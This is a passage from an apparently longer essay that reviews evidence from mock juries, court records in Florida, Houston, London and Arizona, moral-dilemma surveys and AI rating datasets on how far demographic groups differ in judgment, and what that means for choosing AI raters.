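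In the private vote, 50.5% of people on all-White juries chose guilty, against 30.7% of people on mixed juries. Black jurors account for part of this gap, because only 23.3% of them voted guilty. But White jurors on mixed juries also voted guilty less often, at 33.8%, before anyone had discussed the case. If they had voted like the White jurors on all-White juries, about 42% of people on mixed juries would have chosen guilty. So about 8 points of the 20-point gap came from the Black jurors' votes, and 12 came from White jurors voting guilty less often on mixed juries.

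Despite the 21-point gap between Black and White jurors, race explained only about 2% of the variance in private votes. Among White jurors, sitting on a mixed rather than an all-White jury explained about 3%. These estimates come from one case and only 30 Black participants, so the difference between 2% and 3% means little. But the results suggest that the same White person might have voted differently on a jury with a different racial makeup, and that person's demographic profile would not show this.

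The discussions differed as well. Three coders watched the recordings with a list of 46 facts from the trial.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related topics raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Much of the improvement came from the White jurors. On mixed juries, each was the first to raise an average of 5.3 facts and made 0.7 errors, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors on all-White juries. Black jurors raised 4.7 facts each, but they raised more of the race-related topics, as the usual argument for diversity predicts. Somebody mentioned racism on five all-White juries and nine mixed ones. At least one person objected on all five of the all-White juries, but on only two of the mixed ones.

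Only one jury, an all-White one, convicted, and the others acquitted or failed to agree, so Sommers could not compare the final verdicts. Answering the questions about racism also made people less likely to vote guilty in private (34.4%, compared with 47.1% of those who answered the general questions), but it did not measurably change the discussions.

Sommers suspects that sitting with Black jurors made White jurors think about avoiding prejudice and so pay closer attention, but he did not measure this directly. The White jurors may just have wanted the approval of the people in front of them. The coders could see which juries were mixed, although they did not know what Sommers expected to find. A lower rate of guilty votes is not in itself a sign of better judgment. The fall in factual errors is stronger evidence of improvement, because the coders could check each statement against the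 recording of the trial.

The benefit for White jurors depended on the jurors seeing one another and expecting to explain themselves, and most AI rating projects lack these conditions. When raters work alone, a mixed panel adds the minority's views but doesn't make the majority more careful. A developer could try to reproduce the effect by having raters discuss difficult cases in mixed groups before scoring them.

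### Later tests of mixed juries

The largest later test covers a different kind of case, civil claims for damages against companies. Karpowitz and colleagues analysed 499 mock juries from an older project in Phoenix, Arizona. A survey firm had recruited people eligible for jury service and paid them $35 each. Each jury considered one of fifteen claims, such as that of a driver hit by a train or a small child whose pyjamas caught fire. Before and after deliberating, jurors recorded how severely they would punish the company.

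*Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, the researchers' summary on the *Journal of Politics* blog, reports that deliberating with a more diverse group changed individual jurors' minds, but that those changes did not easily change the jury's decision. About 85% of the jurors were White, which left few juries with many minority members.

Kim, Yang and Kim (2024), in *A comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"*, reanalysed the same data. The original result held when they filled in missing answers instead of dropping the people who hadn't given them. But it depended on grouping all people of colour together. When they compared Black jurors with everyone else, racial composition had no significant effect on how severely individuals wanted to punish the company after deliberation.

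Psychologists have also followed up Sommers's work on the quality of discussion. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published an account of a 2022 study by Bergold and Kovera which concludes that communities should make their juries as diverse as possible. Together, the follow-ups give more support to Sommers's claim that a group's make-up affects how its members think than to any claim about which verdict a mixed group will reach.

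### What a simulated case leaves out

Devine and colleagues found 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, 136 of which used mock juries. Most participants were students or local people eligible for jury service. The time allowed for deliberation ranged from one minute to unlimited, and was typically 30 minutes. Most mock-jury studies before 1985 presented the case in writing. Devine and colleagues excluded a much larger and less realistic group of studies in which jurors never deliberate.

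A mock verdict has no consequences for a defendant, and some participants pay little attention. In *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, 128 of the original 612 participants got at least one of four basic questions wrong, such as the defendant's sex or the victim's race. The researchers excluded them, but a court cannot discard a juror's vote afterwards because the juror was confused. Low stakes do not always produce careless answers, however. Sommers's participants estimated the probability of guilt at 64% on average, yet only 41% voted to convict, so many of them seem to have taken the reasonable doubt rule seriously.

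Researchers also tend to choose cases that could go either way, since they would learn little from a case in which everyone agreed. Many real trials are clearer. In a study of about 3,500 trials that Devine and colleagues describe, the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury 78% of the time. Mock juries may therefore exaggerate how much jurors' traits matter in an ordinary trial. A short case summary could exaggerate it further, because it leaves more gaps for jurors to fill with their own assumptions. Mock jurors have also usually not been through jury selection challenges, so the people with the most extreme attitudes remain.

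Other weaknesses work in the opposite direction. People who know that psychologists are watching may hide a prejudice that would influence them in a real jury room. Participants who answer carelessly add noise, which makes every trait look less important than it is. The overall error could go either way, and more experiments of the same type would not reveal which.

Some of these faults matter less for the question about AI. A mock juror who works alone, reads a short text, earns a small payment and never meets the person affected is much more like a rater than a real juror. Researchers also prefer difficult, evenly divided cases, where the choice of raters has the most influence on an AI's answer. The difference between judging facts and judging values still limits the comparison.

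## Court records on what a jury's make-up does to verdicts

Jurors in a real trial know that their verdict may send someone to prison, so court records avoid the main weakness of mock juries. But simply comparing the conviction rates of juries with and without Black members can give the wrong answer, because lawyers help decide who sits on which jury.

Suppose that all-White juries would convict in 60% of weak cases and 90% of strong ones, and that mixed juries hearing the same cases would convict in 50% and 80%. Suppose also that prosecutors try harder to remove Black jurors when the evidence is thin, so all-White juries hear 80% of the weak cases but only 20% of the strong ones. With equal numbers of weak and strong cases, all-White juries would convict in 66% of their trials and mixed juries in 74%. Anyone who saw only these totals would conclude that Black jurors made convictions more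 likely.

Economists get around this by studying the jury pool. Courts call people and assign them to trials at random, so whether a robbery trial's pool includes a Black member has nothing to do with the case. If conviction rates differ between trials with and without a Black member in the pool by more than chance would explain, the difference in pools must be the cause. This method measures the effect of drawing a certain pool, including whatever the lawyers do in response, rather than the effect of seating a certain juror.

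### Two counties in Florida

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this method in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2010; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2012). They studied felony trials held between 2000 and 2010 in Lake and Sarasota counties, Florida. Both counties are mostly White, so some jury pools had no Black members.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
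|---|---|---|
| No Black member | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

These figures support two different conclusions. One is that a more mixed pool removed a racial gap of about 15 points, which is an argument for diverse panels. But the gap closed because Black defendants' conviction rate fell by 10 points while White defendants' rose by 7. The other conclusion is therefore that defendants do better when the pool holds more people of their own race, and that matching a jury to the defendant makes it more lenient. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Anwar (2010), in *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials*, an earlier version of the study, fitted a simple model of jury selection to the same records. The results suggested that jurors of each race vary in how much evidence they need to convict, but that Black and White defendants would both prefer jurors of their own race.

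Conviction rates alone can't show whether the all-White pools treated White defendants fairly or favoured them, because nobody knows how many of those defendants were guilty. The same doubt would arise if someone used identity matching to pick the panel for their own dispute. If they won, it might be because the panel understood them better, or just because it favoured them.

The effect of the pool was much larger than a simple comparison of seated juries would have suggested. The distortion described above may be part of the reason. Another may be that a person can affect a trial without sitting on the jury. For example, a prosecutor with six peremptory challenges who wants to remove six White people from the pool can remove them all. But if the pool also includes a Black man whom she expects to favour the defence, she must either let him sit or use a challenge on him and leave one of the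 six on the jury. The defendant gets a more sympathetic jury either way, though in the second case it may be entirely White. US courts forbid her to remove the man because of his race, but she may give another reason.

Bayer and colleagues found that Black members of the jury pool were just as likely as White members to end up on the jury. Lawyers may still have taken race into account. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could have removed people of different races at similar rates, which would change which individuals of each race remained but leave the racial mix about the same.

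The Florida study compares having no Black members with having at least one, so it gives little idea of what a third or fourth would add. It also covers two counties where Black people are a small minority. But a later study of North Carolina trials by Flanagan (2018) also linked jury make-up to the racial gap in convictions.

### Neighbourhoods in Houston

The same economists then studied Harris County, Texas, a much larger and more diverse place that includes Houston. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021) uses records from the county, where about 300,000 people answered a jury summons and joined a pool between 2005 and 2012. The court recorded their zip codes (postal areas) but not their race.

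Some areas supplied only 30% of the jurors that their population would predict, and many supplied more than 200%. In the over-represented areas, 65% of residents were White and 10% were Black, and the average family income was about $77,000. In the under-represented areas, White and Black residents each made up 26%, and the average family income was about $38,000. Nearly all of this imbalance existed before lawyers questioned anyone. A developer concerned about how to select raters from a pool might therefore gain more by looking at who joined the pool.

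Texas is one of six states where juries can set the sentence in cases that don't involve the death penalty. Anwar and colleagues focused on 734 trials in which the jury could have imposed a life sentence. Each began with a randomly assigned pool of about 65 people. For Black defendants, replacing 10% of the pool (six or seven people) with people from the most over-represented areas added about nine years to the average sentence, with a 95% margin of error of about six years either way. The same change raised the chance of a life sentence by about 9 percentage points.

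The researchers then estimated that if every area supplied its proper share of the pool, the average sentence for Black defendants would fall from 37 years to 22, counting a life sentence as 99 years and an acquittal as zero. The published version, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2022), reports a 50% fall in the median sentence and a 67% fall in the chance of a life sentence. For White defendants, the estimated average rose from 41 years to 46. This is consistent with jurors favouring people like themselves, but with only 104 White defendants, the estimate was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

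These simulations probably overstate the benefit. They rely on 2000 census counts, which made fast-growing suburbs look more over-represented than they were, and the researchers call the results an upper bound. They also assume that people who don't turn up would judge the same way as their neighbours who do. Because the court's case numbers were often wrong, the researchers could match only 62% of the trials to their pools.

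It is also unclear whether race is what matters. Jury pools from mostly White areas were harsher on Black defendants, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for income, schooling and the share of residents born abroad. They suggest that people of any race who live in mixed neighbourhoods may be less hostile to Black defendants, or may better understand how criminal charges come about. If so, users who filled in a twelve-seat form by race alone would leave out a good part of what made these panels differ.

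### The first women on London juries

Women first sat on English juries in 1921, after Parliament opened jury service to them in 1919. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017), in *A Jury of Her Peers*, transcribed handwritten records of more than 3,000 cases from 1918 to 1926 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and compared verdicts before and after women joined juries. Men still made up more than 80% of jurors in the years after 1921, but more than 80% of cases had at least one woman on the jury.

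The overall conviction rate hardly changed, but the rate rose by 16 percentage points for sex offences and fell by 10 points for property crimes and 13 points for violent crimes. In violent cases, the victim's sex had made almost no difference when juries were all male. After women joined, juries convicted about 20 points more often when the victim was female than when the victim was male.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a random draw, because other things may have changed in 1921. The mix of crimes shifted slightly in one of the two courtrooms, and the researchers adjusted for that. They found no change in how often defendants pleaded guilty to a given charge or in how long their sentences were, which makes a general change in the cases less likely. One jury often heard several trials in a row, so they also looked at the later trials in each series. In violent cases among these,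 the number of women on the jury was unrelated to the victim's sex, because the court had seated the jury for an earlier case. The same pattern appeared in these later trials. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2016) also reported that after women joined, juries took longer on average and more often failed to agree on every charge.

More recent studies of women on juries have found much less. A study of 500 trials in Birmingham, published in 1979, found no sign that the make-up of juries affected verdicts. In mock trials that Cheryl Thomas ran with real jurors at English courts, women were at first more likely than men to vote guilty when a man was accused of injuring another man. But women also changed their minds more often, and the difference had disappeared by the final vote.

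Part of the explanation may be that modern juries are usually split almost evenly between men and women. Studies of them mostly compare juries that have six women with juries that have seven, whereas the London study compared juries that had no women with juries that had some. Adding the first members of an excluded group may matter far more than slightly changing their numbers later. If so, it would be more important to include every relevant group among an AI's raters than to get the exact proportions right.

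A juror's sex was also partly a sign of experience and opinion. In Sweden, a professional judge and three lay judges nominated by political parties decide criminal cases together. The same economists found that lay judges from the Left Party, which they describe as feminist, were significantly more likely to convict when the victim of a violent crime was a woman. Choosing judges by politics thus had an effect very similar to that of choosing jurors by sex in London.

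### Evidence, income and what lawyers believe

None of these studies measured the strength of the evidence. Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, could measure it because they had questionnaires from the judge, the lawyers and the jurors in felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. However, they compared seated juries, and although they controlled for the judge's view of the evidence and of the lawyers' skill, this may not have removed all the distortion that jury selection introduces.

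Among jurors who had heard the same case, those with higher incomes and those who were more religious leaned towards the prosecution before deliberating. Black jurors leaned towards the defence, especially when the defendant was also Black. These leanings carried over into verdicts. Richer and more religious juries acquitted on fewer counts, and juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts. The effect of having more Black jurors appeared mainly when both the defendant and the victim were Black.

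The strength of the evidence mattered more than the jury's make-up. Strengthening the evidence by one standard deviation reduced acquittals by as much as replacing four Black jurors on a jury of twelve with jurors of other races, or raising every juror's income by about 40%. This is reassuring about juries in general, but less so about jury selection. A prosecutor can't strengthen the evidence at will, but in a federal felony trial has six peremptory challenges, enough in principle to remove four prospective jurors.

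Lehmann and Smith also looked at how satisfied the lawyers were with their juries, using only answers from before they knew the verdict. Prosecutors preferred richer juries and defence lawyers poorer ones, so both were right about income. But defence lawyers also strongly preferred juries with more women, even though women leaned slightly towards the prosecution at the start and juries with more women were only a little more favourable to defendants in the end. The results on race were too imprecise to show what the lawyers wanted. Together with the misjudgments that the economists found among lawyers in Florida civil trials, this suggests that people who choose jurors professionally understand only some of the traits they use, and that a user filling in a twelve-seat form would probably do no better.

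### Arizona after peremptory challenges

In January 2022 Arizona became the first US state to end peremptory challenges, because its highest court had lost confidence in the existing ban on removing jurors by race. Lawyers can now remove potential jurors only for cause. This is close to the opposite of identity matching, since it takes away most of the lawyers' power to choose who serves.

Juries in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, had been far from representative. In 2019, White people made up about 60% of residents but 80% of jurors, while Hispanic people made up 32% of residents but fewer than 20% of jurors, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries* (2025). *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, by McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, compared the county's trials before and after the reform. McMurdie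 is a judge who had petitioned for the change. On criminal juries, the number of Hispanic jurors rose by 15% and the number of people of colour by 6%. On civil juries, the number of people of colour rose by 15%, but the number of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%.

The figures for criminal trials do not support opponents' prediction that biased people would promise to be fair, stay on the jury and cause deadlocks or wrongful verdicts.

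| Criminal trials in Maricopa County | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hung juries | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Mistrials | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Charges that ended in a guilty verdict | 81.9% | 79.0% |

Courts also needed fewer potential jurors for each one they seated, an average of 3.1 in 2022, down from 4.3. Jury selection took 0.78 days on average, up from 0.72.

None of this isolates the effect of the reform. The county held fewer than half as many criminal trials in 2022 as in 2019, so the kinds of cases tried may have differed, and the fall in convictions is small enough to be due to chance. McMurdie and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic, higher pay for jurors and new questionnaires could also have changed who served. They report that 72% of trial judges had no concerns about the new system. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory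 challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system and found statistically significant differences in their views of the change.

A stable overall conviction rate could hide opposite changes for different defendants, as it did in London. Halper and Kashner (2024) checked for this in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*. They compared the conviction rates of Hispanic and other defendants who faced the same charges in the same year, and measured how the gap changed after the reform. They then subtracted the change over the same period in New Mexico, a neighbouring state that kept peremptory challenges. The gap fell by 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Hispanic defendants were about 8 points more likely than others to be convicted before the reform and about 6 points less likely afterwards. With so much uncertainty,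 the true gap after the reform could well be zero.

Halper and Kashner tried several other versions of the calculation and found that the gap fell by 13 to 17 points. Hispanic defendants did not become noticeably more or less likely to choose a trial or plead guilty once the rules changed, which counts against the possibility that the gap fell because different cases went to trial. The researchers also found no significant change in trials that a judge decides alone, which the reform should not have affected. That check is weak because its margin of error was more than 40 points, so it could not have ruled out a fall of 13 points there too. Better evidence is that the gap fell most in the courtrooms where it had been largest, even though in earlier periods those courtrooms had kept much of their gap from one period to the next.

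The researchers had no information about jurors, and they inferred defendants' ethnicity from surnames. The juror figures from McMurdie and colleagues make the 13-point change in verdicts harder to explain. If fewer than 20% of jurors were Hispanic before the reform, a 15% increase raises the share to 23% at most, adding less than half a person to a jury of twelve. Halper and Kashner say lawyers may have been removing jurors for traits that demographic counts would not show. For example, a prosecutor could have removed White people who seemed sympathetic to minority defendants, or anyone with personal experience of the criminal justice system.

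Arizona's other changes may also have contributed. The state encouraged questionnaires about each case and told judges to stop coaxing doubtful jurors into promising to be fair. New Mexico did not make these changes at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of ending peremptory challenges, and the 13 points are best read as the effect of all the changes together. Even so, the result weakens a common defence of letting lawyers choose jurors, that the two sides cancel each other out. Their choices may balance out in the jury's racial make-up and still leave a jury that is harder on some defendants.

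### How small leanings become large differences

Mock juries showed almost no link between jurors' demographic traits and their votes, while court records show differences of 10 points or more in verdicts. Both findings can be right, partly because the mock-jury averages combine effects that cancel out. Suppose the Florida counties had tried equal numbers of Black and White defendants. Pools with no Black member would have convicted 73.5% of them, and pools with at least one would have convicted 72%. A researcher who compared only these overall rates would have found a difference of 1.5 points and missed a 17-point change in the gap between Black and White defendants. The effect of the pool's racial make-up depended on the defendant's race, just as the effect of jurors' sex in London depended on the type of crime and the victim's sex.

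Majority voting also magnifies small leanings, as in the earlier example of trusting and distrustful jurors, and even a 5-point shift can matter. Suppose each of twelve jurors has a 55% chance of voting guilty on the first ballot, and something about the jury lowers this to 50%. In a study with equal numbers of jurors in the two situations, the change would explain only about a quarter of 1% of the variance in individual votes, roughly the share that mock-jury studies attributed to judging a defendant of another race. But the chance that a majority votes guilty on the first ballot falls from 53% to 39%, and the final verdict usually matches that majority's vote.

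This calculation assumes that every juror shifts a little, and changing only one juror has a much smaller effect. In the private votes that Sommers collected, Black jurors were 21 points less likely than White jurors to vote guilty. Replacing one White juror with a Black juror would therefore lower the chance of a guilty majority by about 5 points at most, because one vote matters only when the other eleven are almost evenly divided. A single vote is unlikely to explain the 10-point fall for Black defendants in Florida, especially since some of those pools probably put no Black juror on the jury.

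Some of the rest may come from White jurors behaving differently on mixed juries, as they did in Sommers's experiment, and some from the way lawyers used their challenges. A lone juror who refuses to convict can also block a unanimous verdict, an effect that individual voting figures would not capture. Court records can't separate these explanations because they don't include the jury's discussion.

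The large estimates are probably also somewhat too large. With a margin of error of 10 points, as in Arizona, only differences of about 10 points or more would be statistically significant, and researchers and journals tend to pay more attention to significant results. If the true effect were 6 points, most studies of that size would miss it, and those that detected it would overestimate it. The Houston effect had better support, but the make-up of the jury pool explained only 2.6% of the variance in Black defendants' sentences, even though changing it might have cut the average sentence by more than a third.

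An AI developer can avoid magnifying small leanings among raters by having the system report the percentage who would object, instead of adopting the majority's answer. A 5-point leaning then stays a 5-point difference in the reported percentage.

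## Surveys and rating data on how far groups differ in moral judgment

Surveys that ask people directly about right and wrong, and the ratings developers use to train their models, are closer than trials to the judgments people want from an AI. Both can also be used to estimate what share of the variance is between groups.

### Men, women and moral dilemmas

Psychologists often study moral outlook with dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. The utilitarian answer is to kill, because more people survive, and the deontological answer is to refuse, because killing breaks a moral rule. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. When the two principles conflicted, men preferred the utilitarian answer more strongly than women did (d = 0.52). Gender explained about 6% of the variance,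 more than any juror trait did in the mock-jury meta-analyses.

People may refuse to kill one person to save five because they care a great deal about the rule against killing, or because they don't care much about the number of lives. Researchers can estimate these two tendencies separately by also using dilemmas in which moral rules and outcomes favour the same decision. Women were more inclined than men to follow moral rules (d = 0.57), while men gave only slightly more weight to outcomes (d = 0.10). *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, reports the same difference in rule-following in American, Chinese and Japanese samples. Other differences were less consistent; for example, women preferred inaction more than men did in the American and Chinese samples but not in the Japanese one.

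A much larger study, *Men, women…who cares?* (Baez, Flichtentrei and colleagues, 2017), found almost no difference between men and women. In it, 10,802 students and professionals who used an online portal answered two dilemmas. One asked whether to flip a switch that would send a runaway trolley towards one man instead of five, and the other whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Women chose the utilitarian answer less often, but the association with sex was only 0.05 for the switch and 0.06 for the footbridge. The measure is Cramér's V, which for two yes-or-no variables equals the size of the correlation, so sex explained less than 0.4% of the variance in either case.

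Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measure the outcome. Averaging a person's answers to many dilemmas reduces the influence of each dilemma's peculiarities, so a weak leaning is easier to detect than in a single answer. If ten answers each had a correlation of 0.06 with sex and 0.2 with one another, their average would have a correlation of 0.11 with sex, and sex would explain about 1.3% of the variance. This is still far below 6%, so the participants or the dilemmas probably differed too. A chatbot usually gets one question at a time, so the smaller figures are a better guide to how much knowing a user's sex would help it.

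Baez and colleagues also compared what people felt with how they described themselves. When participants watched short scenes of someone getting hurt, sex explained about 0.1% of the variance in how sad they felt for the victim. But among the 334 participants who filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy, women rated themselves as more empathic than men did. The researchers suspect that such questionnaires encourage people to answer in line with gender stereotypes. A system that asks users to describe their character could therefore be more influenced by these stereotypes than one that asks them to judge cases.

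Everyday disputes may test moral judgment better than trolley problems do. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge real conflicts from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The study modelled changes of mind rather than differences between groups' verdicts, though sex and nationality helped predict who would waver. When asked a second time, participants who had seen nothing about other people's views switched sides or lost confidence in 5.3% of judgments. The figure was 27.3% among those who learned that most forum users disagreed with them. Some apparently settled differences in values may therefore depend on what people think others believe.

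### Individual traits and countries

For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions from visitors to a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw crashes that the car could not avoid and chose who should die. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than for an old one.

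Of these visitors, 492,921 also reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religious views. None of these traits changed any of the nine preferences studied by as much as 0.1, and none split the respondents into two groups with opposite preferences. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06, but both sexes favoured sparing them. People one standard deviation more religious were more inclined to spare humans over pets, by 0.09, and less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over jaywalkers, by 0.08.

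Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries by their average answers and found three clusters. One contained North America and much of Europe, and another contained Japan and Taiwan together with several mostly Muslim countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan. The researchers describe the differences between clusters as substantial. But they first rescaled each preference by how much the national averages varied, so a preference on which countries barely differed counted as much as one on which they differed sharply. The clusters show which countries resemble one another, but not whether the differences between countries are large compared with disagreement within them. Visitors also chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their countries.

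The format of the questions may have mattered more than any of the six demographic traits, none of which reversed the majority's apparent view. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the website made people appear to value some lives more than others by forcing them to choose between characters. When they ran several studies with a revised format, the majority view reversed, and participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status.

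*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of disagreement within countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's sample to its population on traits including age, sex and education. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. For example, the answers to "I'm struggling with a loss" might include one that appeals to faith and one that says healing takes time.

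The researchers scored these choices on two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual freedom. In every country, scores were most common near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four possible combinations. Knowing that a user is French or Indian therefore leaves much uncertainty about their values. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each person's score on each scale was based on only about seven choices, and someone choosing at random would often have scored far from the middle.

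### Guessing a person's traits from their values

*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's demographic traits can be inferred from their values, as should be possible if the traits largely determined the values. The sample was 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of twelve countries. A language model summarised each person's values from their survey answers, then inferred the demographic items from that summary. The share it got right ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons. It was most accurate on country, and identified every German correctly. It did much worse on education, with 7.5% right in India, and on age, with 10% right in Kenya.

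These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because a trait with many possible answers, such as age, is harder to guess than one with two. The summaries may also have left out useful clues, or the model may have missed them. A better test is how much the traits improve predictions when a model already has other information about the person. Wang and colleagues had the model predict each respondent's answers on one area of life, such as religion or migration, from their answers on the other areas and their demographic traits. It was right 57.4% of the time with the traits and 54.8% without them. When it also had the person's answers on the area in question, removing the traits lowered its accuracy from 90.78% to 90.54%.

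A developer can use these figures to decide which information to collect first. Demographic traits are somewhat useful when the user has said nothing about the topic, but they add almost nothing once the user has answered a few questions about it.

### Who thinks unequal moderation is fair

Developers often ask raters what a moderator should delete, and rarely ask them about trolley problems. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (*Whose Preferences?*, 2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of comments, often toxic, that said much the same thing about two different groups, such as two religions. Each person judged 20 pairs and said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most, which should have made differences between groups of raters easier to detect.

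Age, politics and education had statistically significant effects on raters' own opinions, but sex, race and being LGBTQ+ did not. The significant effects were small. The odds of finding unequal treatment acceptable were 0.79 times as high for raters whose education ended with high school as for university graduates. If opinion were evenly split, that would be a gap of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 5 between independents and Democrats and about 4 between raters under 38 and older ones. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly, so the political effect was not a left-right divide.

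The subject of the comments mattered more than any of these traits. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when the two comments in a pair named different sexes as when they named different races, a gap of about 10 percentage points. The table converts these results and the dilemma results into shares of variance. The conversion assumes two groups of equal size and, for the fairness judgments, an even split of opinion.

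| Comparison | Reported effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, conflicts between rules and outcomes | d = 0.52 | 6.3% |
| Men and women, footbridge dilemma | Cramér's V = 0.06 | 0.4% |
| High school and university graduates, fairness | odds ratio 0.79 | 0.3% |
| Independents and Democrats, fairness | odds ratio 0.81 | 0.3% |
| Under 38 and older, fairness | odds ratio 0.85 | 0.2% |
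| Men and women, fairness | odds ratio 1.01 | under 0.1% |
| Comments about sex and comments about race, fairness | odds ratio 0.68 | 0.9% |

Even added together, the effects of age, politics and education would explain less than 1% of the variance in these fairness judgments. Choosing an adviser who matched the user on all three would reduce expected disagreement by the same fraction.

Lerner and colleagues also asked their raters to guess what the average American would say, and every trait except sex had a significant effect on these guesses. LGBTQ+ raters, for example, had opinions much like everyone else's but were more likely to think that the average American would accept unequal treatment. Demographic traits thus predicted raters' beliefs about other people better than they predicted raters' own opinions. A developer who asks raters to speak for their community may therefore create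 demographic differences that are absent from the raters' own opinions.

### What later analyses of rating datasets found

Around 2023 and 2024, researchers released several datasets that record who each rater was, partly to challenge the assumption that every text has one correct label. In one version of DICES, 104 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. For POPQUORN, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 rated the politeness of emails. The studies behind such datasets often reported that raters' backgrounds affected their answers, but the samples included few people from minority groups. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), only 65 of the 262 offensiveness raters were not White, so a finding about any single minority is based on a few dozen people at most.

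In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined these datasets with ratings of how intimate and how positive tweets were, for a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. As a harder test, they trained a language model to predict each individual rating. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's sex, age, race and education, and a third received the text and an identification number for the rater instead of those traits.

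When the training data included other ratings by the same person, the traits improved the model's predictions somewhat. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. For people absent from the training data, the traits were almost useless. Orlikowski and colleagues found out why by comparing raters with rare and common profiles. The traits helped mainly with people whose combination of sex, age, race and education was unique in the data, because that combination identified them individually. The traits did not consistently improve predictions for raters who shared their profile with many others.

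A new user who has filled in a demographic form is in the same position as those unseen raters. The result suggests that some earlier successes in predicting ratings from demographics came from recognising individuals. It does not prove that the groups were alike, since a model can miss a real pattern, especially with only 104 people in the safety data, and the four traits did not include politics or religion. The result also suggests a practical alternative: each user could judge a few examples, and the model could learn from those judgments.

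*Who and What?* (2026) points to a similar conclusion. It split toxicity ratings into three parts and looked for effects that appeared in all of them. Only two rater characteristics had such effects, which were whether the rater minded seeing the particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are very close to a judgment of toxicity, so this is unsurprising. Some weaker patterns, which appeared in two of the three parts, involved experience, such as whether the rater had been a target of toxic comments or used online forums. This fits Mansbridge's emphasis on shared experience.

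### Why preference data may hide disagreement

PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings, contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, each of whom judged only their own conversations with AI models. Older and younger participants might therefore prefer different answers because they asked about different things. Community Alignment, a later dataset from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the answers, so researchers can compare different people's reactions to the same answers.

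The new dataset also addresses the problem that people can only reveal a preference if the available answers differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four answers to an everyday request by the usual method, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. Someone who wanted religious consolation would usually have had to choose among answers without it, so the data would not have distinguished them from anyone else. When the researchers instructed a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Studies that use ordinary AI answers may therefore underestimate how much individuals and groups disagree.

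*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* found that preferences differed clearly by age. Its 23,404 participants compared 28 models in pairs, on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. But ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically.

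These preferences are also weak evidence about moral judgment. Participants comparing two models declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of the time when asked which model was better overall. The age gap may have more to do with tone or usefulness than with values.

### The topics on which groups differ most

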